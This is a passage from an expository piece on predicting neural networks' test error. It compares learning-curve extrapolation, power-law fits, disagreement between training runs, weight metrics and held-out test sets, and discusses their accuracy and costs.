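The constants were fitted to small networks trained on small samples, then used to predict the error of larger networks trained on larger samples. On ImageNet, the largest network used for fitting had a sixteenth of the weights of a ResNet-50 and saw an eighth of the images. The mean and standard deviation of the relative error were both under 5%. For a network with a test error of 24%, a relative error of 5% is 1.2 percentage points. If computation is proportional to the number of weights times the number of images, training the largest network used for fitting takes about 1/128 of the computation of a full run with the same number of epochs.

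The method assumes that error never rises with size, so it cannot describe double descent. It also keeps all hyperparameters fixed, and it measures every point on the curve with a labelled test set.

Predictions for much larger datasets depend on the formula used to extrapolate. If the test error is 30% with 10,000 images and 25% with 20,000, a pure power law and a power law with a floor of 10% can both fit the two points exactly. For 640,000 images, the first predicts an error of 10.0% and the second 13.6%. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, concludes that power laws are only a good candidate, partly because few studies tested them against alternatives. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (2023) reports that the power law breaks down for very small samples, such as five images per class.

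Estimating how many images a target error requires is harder still. If error falls as n^−0.3, misjudging the error by 5% changes the estimated number of images by about 18%. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022) found that a power law that fits the curve well does not directly give good estimates of this number. Applying a correction factor and collecting the images over several rounds improved the estimates considerably. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) used a neural network that predicts the rest of the curve from the measured points, without retraining.

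### Comparison with a held-out test set

| Method | What it needs besides the network and its training images | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test set | Labelled images | Within about 1 point with 10,000 images |
| Disagreement | A second training run and unlabelled images | About 3 points too low at 34% error |
| Training on fresh images | Up to 100 times as many labelled images | Soft-error often within 3% |
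| Weight metrics | Similar networks with known accuracy | Ranks some series well, others in reverse |
| Learning curve | Many small training runs and a labelled test set | Relative error typically under 5% |

When the test error is 34%, about 960 labelled images are enough to estimate it to within three points at 95% confidence. Disagreement between two runs on the same images was off by roughly the same amount. Labelling 960 images is usually cheaper than training a large network again, so disagreement is mainly useful where labels are expensive or private and the new images resemble the training images.

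Unlike test sets, learning curves can predict a network's error before it is trained. But their constants have to be refitted for each dataset, and the formula does not explain why one architecture has a lower curve than another.

Predicting test error accurately does not require knowing why networks generalise. A test set measures the error of a network that guesses at random as reliably as that of a good one. Using disagreement between networks as the predictor reduces the question of why they generalise to why a vote among them is calibrated, which Jiang and colleagues leave open. Training on fresh images offers the most specific explanation of the five methods, since it attributes the advantage of convolutional networks to faster learning. It is also the least practical predictor, because anyone with five million labelled images would do better to train on all of them.
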